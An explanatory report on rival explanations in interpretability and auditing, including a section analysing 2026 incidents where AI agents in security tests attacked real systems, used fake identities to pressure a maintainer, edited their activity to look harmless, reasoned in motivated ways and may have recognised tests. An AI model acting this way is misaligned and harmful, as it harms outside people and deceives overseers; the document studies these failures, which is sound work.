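The paper illustrates this with two redundant components. In a lending model, these could be components A and B, which each output 1 for a casual application and 0 for a formal one. The model refuses an application if either outputs 1, and half of the applications are casual. Each explanation is a list of the components that matter, and its prediction is the decision the model would make if the others always output 0. The table gives the share of applications for which each explanation's prediction is wrong.

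| Query | Neither matters | A alone | B alone | Both A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What happens with no change? | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| What happens if A is set to 1? | 100% | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| What happens if B is set to 1? | 100% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 83% | 17% | 17% | 0% |

If the investigator asks only the first question, "A alone", "B alone" and "either A or B" all fit without error. Choosing the smallest explanation doesn't help, because "A alone" and "B alone" are equally small, and it rules out "either A or B", the only explanation that answers all the questions correctly. When the investigator sets A to 1, the model refuses formal applications too, although "B alone" predicts that it will approve them. Setting B to 1 also makes the model refuse them, which rules out "A alone".

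The two components are an example of overdetermination, and the main remedy is to add queries. A new query cannot increase the number of explanations that fit perfectly, and may reduce it, because each explanation must pass the new test as well as the old ones. Choosing the query is the hard part in practice. Here the investigator knew which two components to set, but in a large network the backup may be unknown or active only on certain inputs.

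Several explanations can also fit equally well because the allowed explanations are too flexible for the evidence, a problem called underspecification. Suppose the record contains a lender's risk scores for three incomes: 0.6 at $20,000, 0.4 at $40,000 and 0.2 at $60,000. Infinitely many curves pass through these points but only one straight line does, so allowing only straight lines leaves a single explanation. That explanation will be wrong if the true curve bends between the points. The investigator should report the restriction to straight lines as an assumption, and can test it by querying the score at $50,000, where the line predicts 0.3.

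### When analysts choose different settings

Circuits can also differ because a search used too few examples. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) repeatedly drew new samples from the same data and reran the search on each. On average, 56% of the connections found in either of two resulting circuits appeared in both. More data might reduce this instability, but it cannot separate rival circuits that give the same answer to every query. The researchers tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if the average overlap is above 80% across at least 100 samples.

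The analyst's choices are another source of disagreement. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) asked whether two competent analysts studying the same model with the same software would reach the same conclusion. Mahale fixed the analysis plan and the thresholds for success before the main experiment, which used GPT-2 small and the John and Mary task. Mahale then varied the search method, ablation type, altered inputs, performance measure, circuit-size rule, prompt wording and random seed, using only options from published software. One of the seven search methods crashed on every run, which left 15,840 combinations.

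Of these, 7,561 produced a circuit, and in the others no circuit met the size rule. A fixed program turned each circuit into a claim about which layers were mainly responsible and how widely the behaviour was spread. Mahale then calculated the flip rate, the probability that two combinations chosen at random lead to different claims. With N combinations, of which n_c lead to claim c,

F = 1 − Σ_c n_c(n_c − 1) / [N(N − 1)]

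For example, if five of ten analyses point to early layers, three to late layers and two to middle layers, the flip rate is 1 − (20 + 6 + 2)/90, or about 69%.

In Mahale's study the flip rate was 73.2%, out of a maximum of about 89% for nine different claims. The most common claim (41.1%) was that the behaviour was spread widely and mainly in early layers. The next most common (28.5%) was that it was concentrated in a few components and mainly in late layers. A reader who saw only one of these analyses would not have known that an equally defensible one contradicted it.

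Mahale proposes a criterion for companies that file such claims with regulators. If π* is the share of analyses that lead to the most common claim, the claim is fit to file at tolerance α when

π* ≥ 1 − α

Even at the plan's loosest tolerance, 20%, the most common claim would have needed an 80% share, about twice what it had. With this criterion, a regulator doesn't have to decide which settings are correct, but passing it would show only that the analyses agree. All of Mahale's circuits with 5,000 or more connections led to the same claim, and so did random circuits of that size, because a circuit that large includes nearly every component.

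Much of the disagreement came from differences in circuit size. When Mahale limited the claims to layers and compared only circuits of the same size, the flip rate fell to 27.1%, against 38.2% for random circuits of matching sizes. The searches therefore found some information about location, but more than a quarter of the pairs still disagreed. Standardising the performance measure reduced the original flip rate more than standardising any other single setting, but only to 59.4%.

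Bayat Makou and colleagues' results suggest that the circuits might be different versions of one mechanism. Mahale tested this by comparing the circuits' answers. Two circuits were both right or both wrong on 60% of examples, barely more than chance would produce given their accuracy. This is only weak evidence against a single mechanism, because the smallest circuits were right only about half the time and so explained the model poorly. A third of the claims came from circuits of only ten connections.

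The study covers one small model and one task. Mahale planned a replication on a Pythia model but had not run it when the paper appeared in August 2026. Over half of the combinations that produced a claim used one of the four performance measures, because the other three more often produced no circuit. The 73.2% figure therefore describes these analyses and may not hold for circuit research in general.

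### Does it matter if several explanations fit?

Some researchers are realists about mechanisms, meaning they hold that a network carries out one particular algorithm and that an explanation should identify it. The XOR results don't refute this view, because a true explanation could be among the thousands that passed. But as *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues, realists have even more reason to care about identifiability, since evidence that fits many algorithms can't show which one is true. We may never be able to decide between some rival explanations. Méloux and colleagues give an example from physics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics describe different underlying quantities but make identical predictions.

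A common response is to choose the simplest explanation. Simplicity gives a single answer for the three risk scores, but it leaves a tie between two wrong explanations for the two redundant components. It didn't single out an explanation in the XOR experiments either. Méloux and colleagues also ask why one extra neuron should be enough to dismiss an entirely different explanation.

Pragmatists judge an explanation by whether it helps people predict or control the system, so they may accept several explanations at once. Wu and colleagues partly took this position when they defended learned patches against the criticism that such patches activate dormant pathways. The patches still predicted and changed the model's behaviour, as the researchers wanted.

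The lending model with two redundant components shows when this is enough. An applicant wants to know whether formal wording would lead to approval, and "A alone", "B alone" and "both" all predict that it would, so the applicant doesn't need to choose between them. An engineer who wants to stop the model from penalising casual wording does need to choose, because if they believe "A alone" and remove only A, B will still cause refusals. The choice between rival explanations therefore matters when they would lead someone to act differently. Rival explanations may also give the same predictions for every case tested so far but different predictions for a new one, so the pragmatic defence is weaker if people will use the explanation in new conditions.

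### A check for rivals

An investigator who has an explanation that passed its tests can look for rivals as follows:

1. **Write down the alternatives.** For a group of neurons that affects refusals, these include a constant signal, a response to vacations instead of wording, and a backup elsewhere in the network.
2. **Find a test that separates them.** Copying in activations from another casual application for a vacation loan should have little effect if the neurons respond to wording or vacations. Activations from a casual application to repair a roof should matter if the neurons respond to vacations, and activations from a formal application for a vacation loan should matter if they respond to wording. If neither matters, a constant signal is more likely. To look for a backup, the investigator also has to change other components together with these.
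3. **Repeat the search with the first answer excluded.** If it finds another circuit that works as well, the investigator should test each circuit on the other's cases to see whether they differ in what they compute.
4. **Vary the settings.** The investigator lists the choices that a competent analyst could defend, draws combinations at random and counts how many lead to the same claim.
5. **Run the same analysis on a null model.** Agreement between settings means little if the null model leads to the same claim.

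The fourth step can take as few as 14 runs. If fewer than 80% of the possible combinations led to a claim, the probability that 14 random ones would all lead to it is below 0.8¹⁴, or about 4%. Fourteen agreeing results are therefore reasonable evidence that the claim meets Mahale's loosest standard, 80%, for that list of settings. The strictest standard, 95%, requires 59 agreeing results.

If several explanations survive, the investigator should report all of them or the conclusion they share. For example, before anyone has set the two redundant components separately, the report could state that casual wording leads to refusal through A, B or both. That is less specific than naming A, but the engineer would know to test B before declaring the problem fixed.

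## Inferring beliefs and intentions from a partial record

When an explanation cites a model's beliefs, other explanations are especially likely to fit the same record, because a belief affects behaviour only in combination with a goal. Gemma might have refused the vacation loan because it predicted a default and aimed to avoid losses. It might equally have predicted repayment and aimed to discourage borrowing for vacations. Both combinations produce the same refusal, but if a relative guarantees the loan, a model that aims to avoid losses should approve it, while one that aims to discourage vacation borrowing should still refuse.

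### What an attributed belief predicts

*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) follows the philosopher Daniel Dennett in treating beliefs as a way to predict behaviour. A bear hibernates as if it believes that cold weather makes food scarce. This description helps people predict what bears will do as the climate changes, regardless of how a bear's mind works.

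A claim about a model's belief can be read as a claim about how the model would behave if its information were different. Suppose an investigator claims that an agent attacked a company's server because it believed the server was part of an exercise. If the investigator is right, the agent would have stopped on learning that the server was real. It would also have behaved the same way whether the server was real or simulated, as long as it couldn't detect the difference.

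If an agent has a goal, we can expect it to try another route if the first one fails, and to stop once it has the result. The agent intended an expected result of its action if it would have acted differently had it believed the action wouldn't produce that result. Harm that the agent expected but didn't need is a side effect, because the agent would have acted the same way had it expected no harm.

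We can't infer the agent's belief or its goal from an attack alone. Suppose the agent assigns probability p to the server being real, gives weight h to avoiding harm to a real company, and places a value of 1 on finishing the exercise. It attacks if p × h is less than 1, which can happen because p is low or because h is low.

| Agent | p | h | p × h | Attacks? | Attacks if certain the server is real? |
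|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful but mistaken | 0.05 | 10 | 0.5 | Yes | No, because 1 × 10 = 10 |
| Well informed but careless | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.475 | Yes | Yes, because 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 |

A hint may not make the two agents behave differently, even though certainty does. If a hint raises the careful agent's probability from 5% to 9%, the product is only 0.9, so the agent still attacks. An investigator who changes the evidence and sees no change in behaviour therefore has to check how much the agent's belief changed.

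### How far behaviour in one setting predicts behaviour in another

Bellot and colleagues study an easier case, in which the observer knows what the agent is trying to maximise and is uncertain only about its beliefs. They assume that the agent has an internal causal model of the world and chooses the decision that is best according to that model. They also assume that the agent is grounded, meaning that its model correctly predicts the effects of every decision in the setting where people have observed it. The observer knows those effects too.

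Their example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, here called A and B. With recovery as the measure of success, the observed outcomes are:

| Outcome | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| Good blood pressure, recovers | 20% | 40% |
| Good blood pressure, does not recover | 20% | 0% |
| Poor blood pressure, recovers | 20% | 20% |
| Poor blood pressure, does not recover | 40% | 40% |

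Treatment B cures 60% of patients and A cures 40%, so the AI chooses B. Now suppose a hospital uses the AI for patients who also take a second drug that gives all of them good blood pressure. The observations don't show how the 60% of patients who had poor blood pressure would respond with good blood pressure. The AI's model might predict that anywhere from none to all of them would recover, so its expected recovery rate could be anything from 20% to 80% for A and from 40% to 100% for B. These ranges overlap, so the AI's past behaviour doesn't show which treatment it would choose.

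In general, for an outcome Y that is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and a change that sets Z to 1 for everyone, the observer can rule out decision d′ if some other decision d satisfies

P_d(Y = 1, Z = 1) > P_d′(Y = 1, Z = 1) + P_d′(Z = 0)

The left side is the lowest success rate the agent could expect from d, and the right side is the highest it could expect from d′. Bellot and colleagues prove that this condition is exact. If no pair of decisions satisfies it, every decision remains possible under some internal model that fits the observations. They also prove a version for agents that have information about each case.

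The last term makes the bounds narrower when the new condition was already common. Suppose 90% of patients already had good blood pressure, and the share of all patients who both had it and recovered was 45% under A and 72% under B. The AI could then expect at most 55% of patients to recover under A and at least 72% under B, so it would certainly choose B. Observations from several settings also narrow the bounds. But if the AI learns that something about blood pressure will change, but not how, the observer can't rule out any decision.

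The same reasoning applies to an agent that has worked mostly on simulated targets. Its record contains little evidence of what it would do if it believed a target was real, so the bounds are wide. Investigators of real incidents usually don't know how much weight the agent gives to harm either, which makes their problem harder than the one in the theorem. But they can also use evidence that the theorem leaves out, including the agent's written reasoning and the results of replaying its run with different information.

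### Two incidents and their first explanations

Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) faced this problem in the summer of 2026, after AI agents attacked real targets in their security tests. The agents had to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic told its agents there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it open. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 used that access to publish a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed. AISI had allowed internet access on purpose. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5's unsanctioned actions affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs at AISI. In the most serious run, the model tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and used invented identities to pressure the maintainer, who refused.

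The investigators had to work out whether Mythos 5 believed these targets were simulated. Its reasoning repeatedly described them as simulated, and it called the people in the AISI incident "personas". In July, Anthropic concluded that its models had attacked real systems because they believed they were in a simulation. In August, AISI more cautiously called its evidence on this question a "mixed picture".

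In September, Anthropic withdrew its July explanation and wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

### What the environment showed

Anthropic tested whether the targets looked so much like a simulation that any careful reader would have been fooled. It showed each tool result Mythos 5 had received during the incident to a separate copy of the model, without the surrounding transcript. The copies judged 79% of these results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, Mythos 5 clearly identified such signs after 1% of its actions, described the result as part of the simulation after 72%, and didn't address the question after 27%.

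The gap is partly reasonable, since the copies hadn't read that there was no internet access. But enough evidence should outweigh an instruction. Suppose the instruction justifies odds of 99 to 1 that the network is simulated, and each result is twice as likely to come from a real system as from a simulated one. Seven independent results would multiply the odds of a real system by 2⁷, or 128, making a real system more likely than a simulated one. The actual results weren't fully independent, because a good enough replica of the internet would produce them all. Another Anthropic model, which attacked real systems in a separate incident, reached that conclusion after running tests.

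In AISI's October follow-up report, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) examined the reasons that models gave for calling the maintainer simulated and listed 15 kinds of invalid argument. The most common cited a file showing that the maintainer used an AI coding assistant. Many human programmers have such a file, so it barely changes the odds that the maintainer was simulated. Another was that a real exercise would never authorise an attack on an outsider, which assumes that the exercise had authorised this one.

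Mythos 5 used more of these invalid arguments than any other model in the comparison, including less capable Anthropic models, so a lack of ability is unlikely to explain them. All of the invalid arguments also favoured simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues call this motivated reasoning, meaning that the model reached the conclusion that let it continue with its task.

When the researchers questioned Mythos 5 after each step of replayed attacks, it also became more likely to call the maintainer simulated as the attack went on. But a different model reviewed the new evidence from these replays and judged that it pointed against any connection between the maintainer and the exercise in 18 of 25 runs, and towards one in a single run. Anthropic found a similar shift in its own incident, where the share of answers that acknowledged a possible real-world effect fell from a peak of about 88%, soon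 after Mythos 5 chose its plan, to about 15% within 200 actions.

### Changing what the model knew

These results cast doubt on how Mythos 5 reached its stated belief, but they don't show whether the belief guided its actions. Both teams tested this by replaying the incidents with different information.

Anthropic replayed the run from just before Mythos 5 committed to publishing the package, adding signs that the network was real. The model's reasoning then mentioned that possibility in about 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but the rate at which it acted outside the exercise stayed at about 45%. This result would fit either an indifferent agent or the careful agent in the table above. The careful agent's estimate of the probability that the network is real can rise without reaching the level at which it would stop, since a model can write that a system may be real and still consider that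 unlikely.

The result was different after a stronger change, in which a line in the latest tool output stated outright that the host was live on the public internet. Mythos 5 never published the package by its original route in these replays, although in 22% of them it looked for a simulated way to publish it. This is evidence that the model was not completely indifferent to whether the target was real.

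The October replays from AISI are harder to reconcile with the idea that the agent was careful but mistaken. During long runs, software periodically condenses the agent's history into a summary, which the agent then works from. Järviniemi and colleagues added up to 16 clarifications to one of these summaries, such as that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. With about four of them, Mythos 5, when asked, said more often than not that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. With all 16, it still carried out, attempted or prepared an attack in all 25 runs. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in three of 25 runs.

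Six of the seven models in the researchers' main comparison often continued even though they said, when asked, that continuing would harm real people. The result depended partly on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, three models showed a clear gap between their answers and their actions.

The replays support the claim that Mythos 5 would have correctly said it was attacking a real person if someone had asked. They don't establish that it knew this during the attack, because a question makes a model consider something that it might never raise while working. Across the models, explicit reasoning about real-world harm appeared in only 11% to 57% of the runs in which they attacked.

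The position of the information also mattered. Anthropic inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% when three of its own turns came after the reminder. This may help explain why a notice in the latest output stopped it in Anthropic's replays while clarifications in a summary did not stop it in AISI's. It also means that there may be no single answer to what the model believed over the whole run.

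### Signs of concealment

If Mythos 5 privately treated its targets as real while writing that they were simulated, its answers might depend on who would read them. When Anthropic presented a question as a private note that no operator would see, the share of answers acknowledging possible harm rose from 13% to 27%. In another test, Anthropic asked the model why it was continuing after admitting some chance of harm. The model withdrew the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or reduced its actions in 7%. Once, it gave a 5% probability that its target was real, then lowered this to 1–2% when challenged.

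These answers are inconsistent, so they can't all be accurate reports of a stable belief. We can't tell from them which answer was accurate, or whether the model had a stable belief.

Anthropic also looked for hidden doubts with a tool that describes activations in words. The tool's descriptions contained signs of a real environment for 44 of the 234 actions whose text referred to a simulation. Such tools can invent content, so Anthropic treats this result as only weakly suggestive. In some later answers, the tool described the model as "building a justification for continuing", but the text of those answers argued for continuing, so the description may have just restated it.

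The AISI transcript contained a more misleading clue, a refusal to continue with the task. Järviniemi and colleagues attribute the refusal to a separate model that summarises the reasoning, because similar refusals appeared in 15% to 45% of replays with summarised reasoning, depending on the model. An investigator who attributed the refusal to Mythos 5 would have wrongly concluded that it had second thoughts.

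The fake identities are better evidence of an intention. *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that in October Anthropic called their use "a severe form of dishonesty". When someone publicly questioned the code, the agent also edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The obvious explanation is that it intended to mislead whoever reviewed the code. Replaying the task with every change accepted automatically would test this, because the identities would then serve no purpose. But even if the agent clearly intended to deceive the reviewer, that wouldn't show that it believed the reviewer was a real person, since it would have had to deceive a simulated reviewer too.

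### A model that knew its target was real

In another of Anthropic's incidents, Claude Opus 4.7 was supposed to break into a fictional company's chat application but instead attacked a real company with almost the same name. In its reasoning text, it correctly identified the website as real rather than simulated. When Anthropic questioned the model at various points, it answered 89% of the time that the company was real and 75% of the time that it had authorisation.

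Anthropic then changed its information about reality and about permission separately:

| Addition to the transcript | Runs in which it accessed the real system |
|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| A record showing that the company was years old | 67% |
| A notice on the system that access was not permitted | 23% |
| An operator's message prohibiting access | 0% |

Information about permission had a large effect, while information about whether the company was real had almost none. We would expect this if the model already believed the company was real but thought it was allowed to attack. Another possible explanation is that the model had no view about permission and simply obeyed a new prohibition. It questioned its authorisation in its reasoning in only 1.5% of replays, and when Anthropic asked who had authorised it, it conceded every time that nobody had. A notice confirming that the company had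 agreed to take part would help separate the explanations, because it should change little if the model already assumed permission.

The model that had mistaken the internet for a replica eventually recognised a real company's name and stopped. It stopped in only 5.5% of replays from the same point, so the original stop doesn't show a consistent concern for real victims. When Anthropic changed the name to a fictional one, the model never stopped. When Anthropic started the model's reasoning with a statement that the company was real, it stopped every time. The original stop therefore depended both on evidence that the company was real and on chance.

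### Better behaviour, or better recognition of tests

Good behaviour can also come from different combinations of belief and goal. Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models through 100 simulated security exercises. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an uninvolved party in 60% of runs, and its successor Mythos 5.1 did so in 0.3%. Mythos 5.1 might be more careful about harm, or it might be better at recognising that someone is testing its conduct. Only 2% of Mythos 5's runs included reasoning that someone might be testing its conduct, while such reasoning was much more common in the newer Anthropic models.

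According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about which explanation is right. In September, Anthropic had found that more alignment training reduced biased reasoning on a separate test, which supports the view that training helped. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't confidently attribute the improvement to better alignment.

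How often a model recognises a test doesn't show how much that recognition affects its behaviour. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) discusses a later model, Mythos 5.2. In 43% of Anthropic's audit transcripts for that model, internal readouts linked treating the situation as a test to a choice the model made. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the size or direction of the effect on the model's behaviour. To estimate it, investigators would need to compare the same exercises with and without the signs that reveal a test, or suppress the model's internal representation of being tested and see whether its behaviour gets worse.

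### What stayed open

By October, the evidence had established that Mythos 5 could recognise signs of a real system, that its stated confidence in the simulation did not follow from those signs, and that it often continued under conditions in which it would have acknowledged harm if asked. The July explanation, an ordinary false belief, is therefore inadequate. Why the model reasoned this way, and whether its statements matched its internal state, remained open. Some further replays could narrow the possibilities:

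| Open question | Replay that would help decide it |
|---|---|
| Did the task bias how the model read the evidence? | Keep the evidence the same but let the model finish only if the target is real. A biased model should now find reasons to call it real. |
| Did the model's own summary mislead it? | Compare the original AISI summary with the neutral version, from the same point. |
| Did it internally treat the target as real? | Find an internal signal that tracks what the model has learned about its target in known cases, then change the signal and see whether the attack stops. |
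| Would it have stopped if certain? | Repeat an unmistakable notice before every action, and ask separate copies for the probability that the target is real. |

AISI's original summary used words such as "persona" and "sim" for real people and systems. Järviniemi and colleagues replaced these with neutral terms in all their experiments, so their replays don't show how much the original wording contributed. Anthropic's results suggest that summaries can matter. The share of answers acknowledging real-world effects was near zero for much of the transcript Anthropic studied, then jumped to about 40% immediately after software condensed the history for the second time.

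These replays have to use simulated targets, since nobody can responsibly let the model attack real people again. If the model calls its target simulated in a replay, it is correct, even if it reached that conclusion by the same poor reasoning as in the original incident.

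## Calculating how uncertain the explanation is

In AISI's replays with all 16 clarifications, Mythos 5 carried out, attempted or prepared an attack in all 25 runs. Further runs could still turn out differently, because a model with a 10% chance of doing none of these in each run would produce the same result about 7% of the time (0.9²⁵). An investigator should therefore report a range with each figure, and that range should account for other sources of uncertainty as well as chance.

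In a hypothetical audit, a lender's model refused 200 loans. Records of the model's reasoning survive for 150 of them, and 45 of those records cite the loan's purpose. The auditor wants to know how often the model would have approved the same application with a different purpose. Four kinds of error can affect an estimate based on those 45 citations.

| Source of error | In the audit | Remedy | Do more refusals of the same kind help? |
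|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | The logged refusals may be unusual by chance | An interval, or a larger sample | Yes |
| Measurement | The model may use the purpose without citing it, or cite it without using it | Error rates from cases where the cause is known | No |
| Missing records | 50 refusals have no reasoning | Bounds, or recovering the logs | No |
| Rival explanations | Another cause could produce the same citations | An experiment that separates the causes | No |

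*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* divides the errors slightly differently. Its list includes misspecification, where even the best allowed explanation fits badly, and a mismatch between what someone measured and what they claim. An auditor who counted citations and reported them as uses would make the second mistake.

### Sampling error

The reasoning cites the purpose in 45 of 150 logged refusals, or 30%. For n independent cases and an observed share c, an approximate 95% interval is

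c ± 1.96 √(c(1 − c)/n)

which here gives 30% ± 7.3 points, or about 23% to 37%. Intervals calculated this way contain the true rate in about 95% of samples. The true rate here is how often the model would cite the purpose over a long run of similar refusals. For the 150 logged refusals themselves, the share is exactly 30%. With 1,500 logs, the margin would shrink to 2.3 points.

The formula assumes the cases are independent. If the 150 refusals came from 30 brokers who each sent five nearly identical applications, the auditor would have closer to 30 independent cases, and the interval would be about 14% to 46%.

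### Missing records

The 50 refusals without logs might all have cited the purpose, or none of them might have. If m is the share of records missing, the share of all refusals that cited it lies between

(1 − m)c  and  (1 − m)c + m

With 25% of the logs missing (m = 25%), the bounds are 22.5% (45 of 200) and 47.5% (95 of 200). They require no assumption about the missing cases. The gap between them always equals m, so collecting 2,000 refusals with a quarter of the logs missing would still leave a gap of 25 points. Recovering half of the missing logs would cut it to 12.5 points.

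The auditor can narrow the bounds only by assuming something about the missing cases. If a disk failure destroyed the logs at random, 30% is a reasonable estimate for all 200. It is a poor estimate if the lender kept logs longer when applicants complained, because complaints may be more common when the purpose mattered. A compromise is to assume that the citation rate among the missing cases is within 20 points of the rate among the logged ones. The share for all 200 then lies between 25% and 35%, and the report should state the assumption next to that range.

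### Correcting for imperfect detection

Suppose that the model cites the purpose in 60% of the cases where it made a difference and in 5% of the cases where it didn't. Call these rates s and f, and let u be the share of refusals in which the purpose made a difference. The citation rate is then

c = s·u + f·(1 − u)

and solving for u gives

u = (c − f)/(s − f) = (0.30 − 0.05)/(0.60 − 0.05) = 45.5%

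Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it when one language model grades another's answers, since the grader also makes two kinds of mistake. To measure s and f, the auditor can rerun a separate set of refused applications with the purpose changed, sort them by whether the decision changed, and count the original citations in each group.

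By this estimate, the purpose made a difference in about 68 of the 150 logged refusals. It could have made a difference in anywhere from none to all of the other 50, so the bounds for all 200 are 34% and 59%. The auditor should correct the logged cases first and then add the missing ones. Applying the correction to the uncorrected bounds of 22.5% and 47.5% would give 32% and 77%. The 77% is too high because it is calculated as if all 50 missing texts cited the purpose, although the model cites it only 60% of the time even when it matters.

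These bounds treat s and f as known exactly. If the auditor estimated s from n₁ test cases and f from n₀, the standard error of u is approximately

√[ c(1 − c)/n + u²·s(1 − s)/n₁ + (1 − u)²·f(1 − f)/n₀ ] / (s − f)

With 100 test cases of each kind, the 95% interval for the logged refusals is 29% to 62%. If the two rates were certain, it would be 32% to 59%. Even with unlimited logs, the test cases would leave a margin of about nine points. Most of that margin comes from the 60% figure, so further test cases should mainly be ones where the purpose made a difference. If a quarter of the logs always go missing, the range for all the model's refusals widens to about 22% to 71%, allowing for sampling, measurement and missing records together.

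Dividing by s − f magnifies errors when s and f are close. In the audit, an error of one point in the citation rate moves the estimate by 1.8 points. If s were 15% instead of 60%, the same error would move it by 10 points. The estimate can be negative when the citation rate is below f, and *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) replaces such results with zero.

Borrowing s and f from a different model is a more serious danger. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had the same grader, Mistral Large, mark two models' answers to biology questions. For one model s − f was 0.09, and for the other it was 0.38. In one subject, using shared error rates to compare the two models gave a confident estimate that the worse model was better. In Fiedler's simulations, a gap of 0.3 between the models' values of s − f made the corrected comparison less accurate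 than the raw one. Another correction, which uses test cases from each model separately, produced 95% intervals that contained the true value close to 95% of the time.

Disclosure rates differ just as much, ranging from about 40% to 90% in Young's hint tests. With f at 5%, borrowing an s of 40% would raise the audit's estimate to 71%, while borrowing an s of 90% would lower it to 29%.

The auditor also has to identify citations the same way in the logs and the test cases, because disclosure rates depend on the classification method. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, shows that the method can change which models look best. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of 12 models, with 98.9%, under a search for set phrases backed up by a panel of three language models. It ranked seventh, with 68.3%, when Claude Sonnet 4 was the judge. The disagreement was mostly in one direction.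 For hints based on a user's opinion, the panel method counted 883 cases that Claude rejected, while Claude counted only two that the panel method rejected. Claude's instructions were stricter because they required the hint to serve as a reason for the answer, and collecting more cases would not reconcile the two definitions.

### What silence is worth

Bayes' rule also shows how much an investigator can learn when the reasoning doesn't mention a factor. If π is the probability, before reading the text, that the model used the factor, then

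P(used | not mentioned) = π(1 − s) / [π(1 − s) + (1 − π)(1 − f)]

Suppose a model discloses a cue in 25% of the cases where it used it, as Yanda Chen and colleagues found for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and never mentions it otherwise. Starting from 50%, silence lowers the probability only to

0.5 × 0.75 / (0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 1) = 43%

With a disclosure rate of 90%, it would fall to 9%. The prior also matters and is often a guess. At the 25% disclosure rate, silence lowers a prior of 90% to 87% and a prior of 10% to 8%, so the investigator should show the result for several priors.

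In the audit, the purpose probably made a difference in 91% of the refusals whose reasoning mentions it and in 26% of the 105 refusals whose reasoning doesn't. Those 105 therefore include about 27 of the estimated 68 refusals in which the purpose made a difference.

Rerunning the model may reduce uncertainty less than it seems to. If each run had a separate 25% chance of disclosing the cue, ten silent runs would lower the 50% prior to about 5%. But the average would also be 25% if the model always disclosed a quarter of cues and never disclosed the rest. In that case, ten silent runs would lower the prior only to 43%, the same as one silent run. Researchers have to repeat runs on the same cue and see whether disclosure varies to find out which is closer to the truth.

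### Rival explanations

The audit's corrected estimate depends on the 5% rate of false citations. Suppose that short credit histories caused the refusals, and that the model cited the purpose in 30% of them even though it made no difference. Then f is 30% and

u = (0.30 − 0.30)/(0.60 − 0.30) = 0

The same 45 citations now also fit an explanation in which the purpose never mattered. Collecting ten times as many logs would not distinguish the two explanations, because the logs would contain about 450 citations under either one. The auditor can distinguish them by rerunning the logged applications with a different purpose. About 45% of the decisions should change if the purpose mattered, and none should if it didn't.

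Until someone runs that test, the answer should be a confidence set, which contains every explanation not rejected at a chosen significance level. Here, it contains both explanations.

### Bootstrapping an explanation

There is a simple formula for the sampling error of a percentage, but not for that of a ranking of inputs or a circuit. The bootstrap estimates sampling error without a formula. The analyst draws a new dataset of the same size from the original cases, allowing repeats, and reruns the whole analysis. After hundreds or thousands of repetitions, the spread of the results estimates the sampling error. For the audit, the middle 95% of the results would again run from about 23% to 37%.

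If cases come in groups, the analyst should redraw whole groups, such as all the applications from one broker. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* did this with 82 scientific papers, each with several reviews. In each of 10,000 draws, it also redrew the two accuracy rates of the classifier that compared the reviews, so the final interval accounted for both sampling and measurement error.

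The analyst can treat random seeds in much the same way, by rerunning the method with new ones. Settings are different because there is no natural population to draw them from. The spread across settings, which the flip rate summarises, depends on which settings the analyst chose to include, so presenting it as a 95% interval would be misleading.

Méloux and colleagues' bootstrapped circuits shared only 56% of their connections on average, and they traced part of this instability to the prompts. When they measured each connection's effect exactly in GPT-2 small, the standard deviation across prompts was often close to half the average effect. With a fast approximation, it often exceeded the average. A circuit search keeps only the highest-scoring connections, so small changes in score near the cut-off can add or remove many of them.

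Better scoring can reduce this part of the error. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, split the path from one input to another into small steps. The standard method gives the slope at each step equal weight, but their method weights it by how far the activation moved at that step. The circuits it found on different samples of 1,000 prompts overlapped at least as much as the standard method's did.

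Differences in wording remain a problem. On a task that required matching verbs to singular or plural nouns, sentence templates fell into two groups in GPT-2 small, and circuits from different groups shared almost no connections. Averaging over more sentences would give a more stable circuit, but it might not describe either group. Méloux and colleagues found that paraphrasing changed circuits less than resampling did, with an average overlap of 80%, but they didn't paraphrase the prompts for the verb task.

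Wu and colleagues also found that some alarming scores for single prompts come from the way researchers define the score. The usual measure of a circuit's error is

|1 − (effect in the circuit)/(effect in the full model)|

If the full model's effect is 0.01 and the circuit's is 0.05, the relative error is 400%, although the two differ by only 0.04.

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, turn resampling into a guarantee. They run a circuit search on 1,000 random subsets of the data. In their image experiments, a component enters the circuit if the search includes it in more than 95% of subsets, and the method abstains on components with no clear majority either way. With 99.9% confidence, the decisions that remain would be the same after anyone added, removed or replaced up to r examples, where

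r = log(1.5 − τ)/log(d), rounded down

Here τ is the required majority and d is the chance of deleting each example. For τ = 0.95 and d = 0.6, the formula gives 1.17, so the guarantee covers a change to just one example. Larger datasets allowed values of r up to 59.

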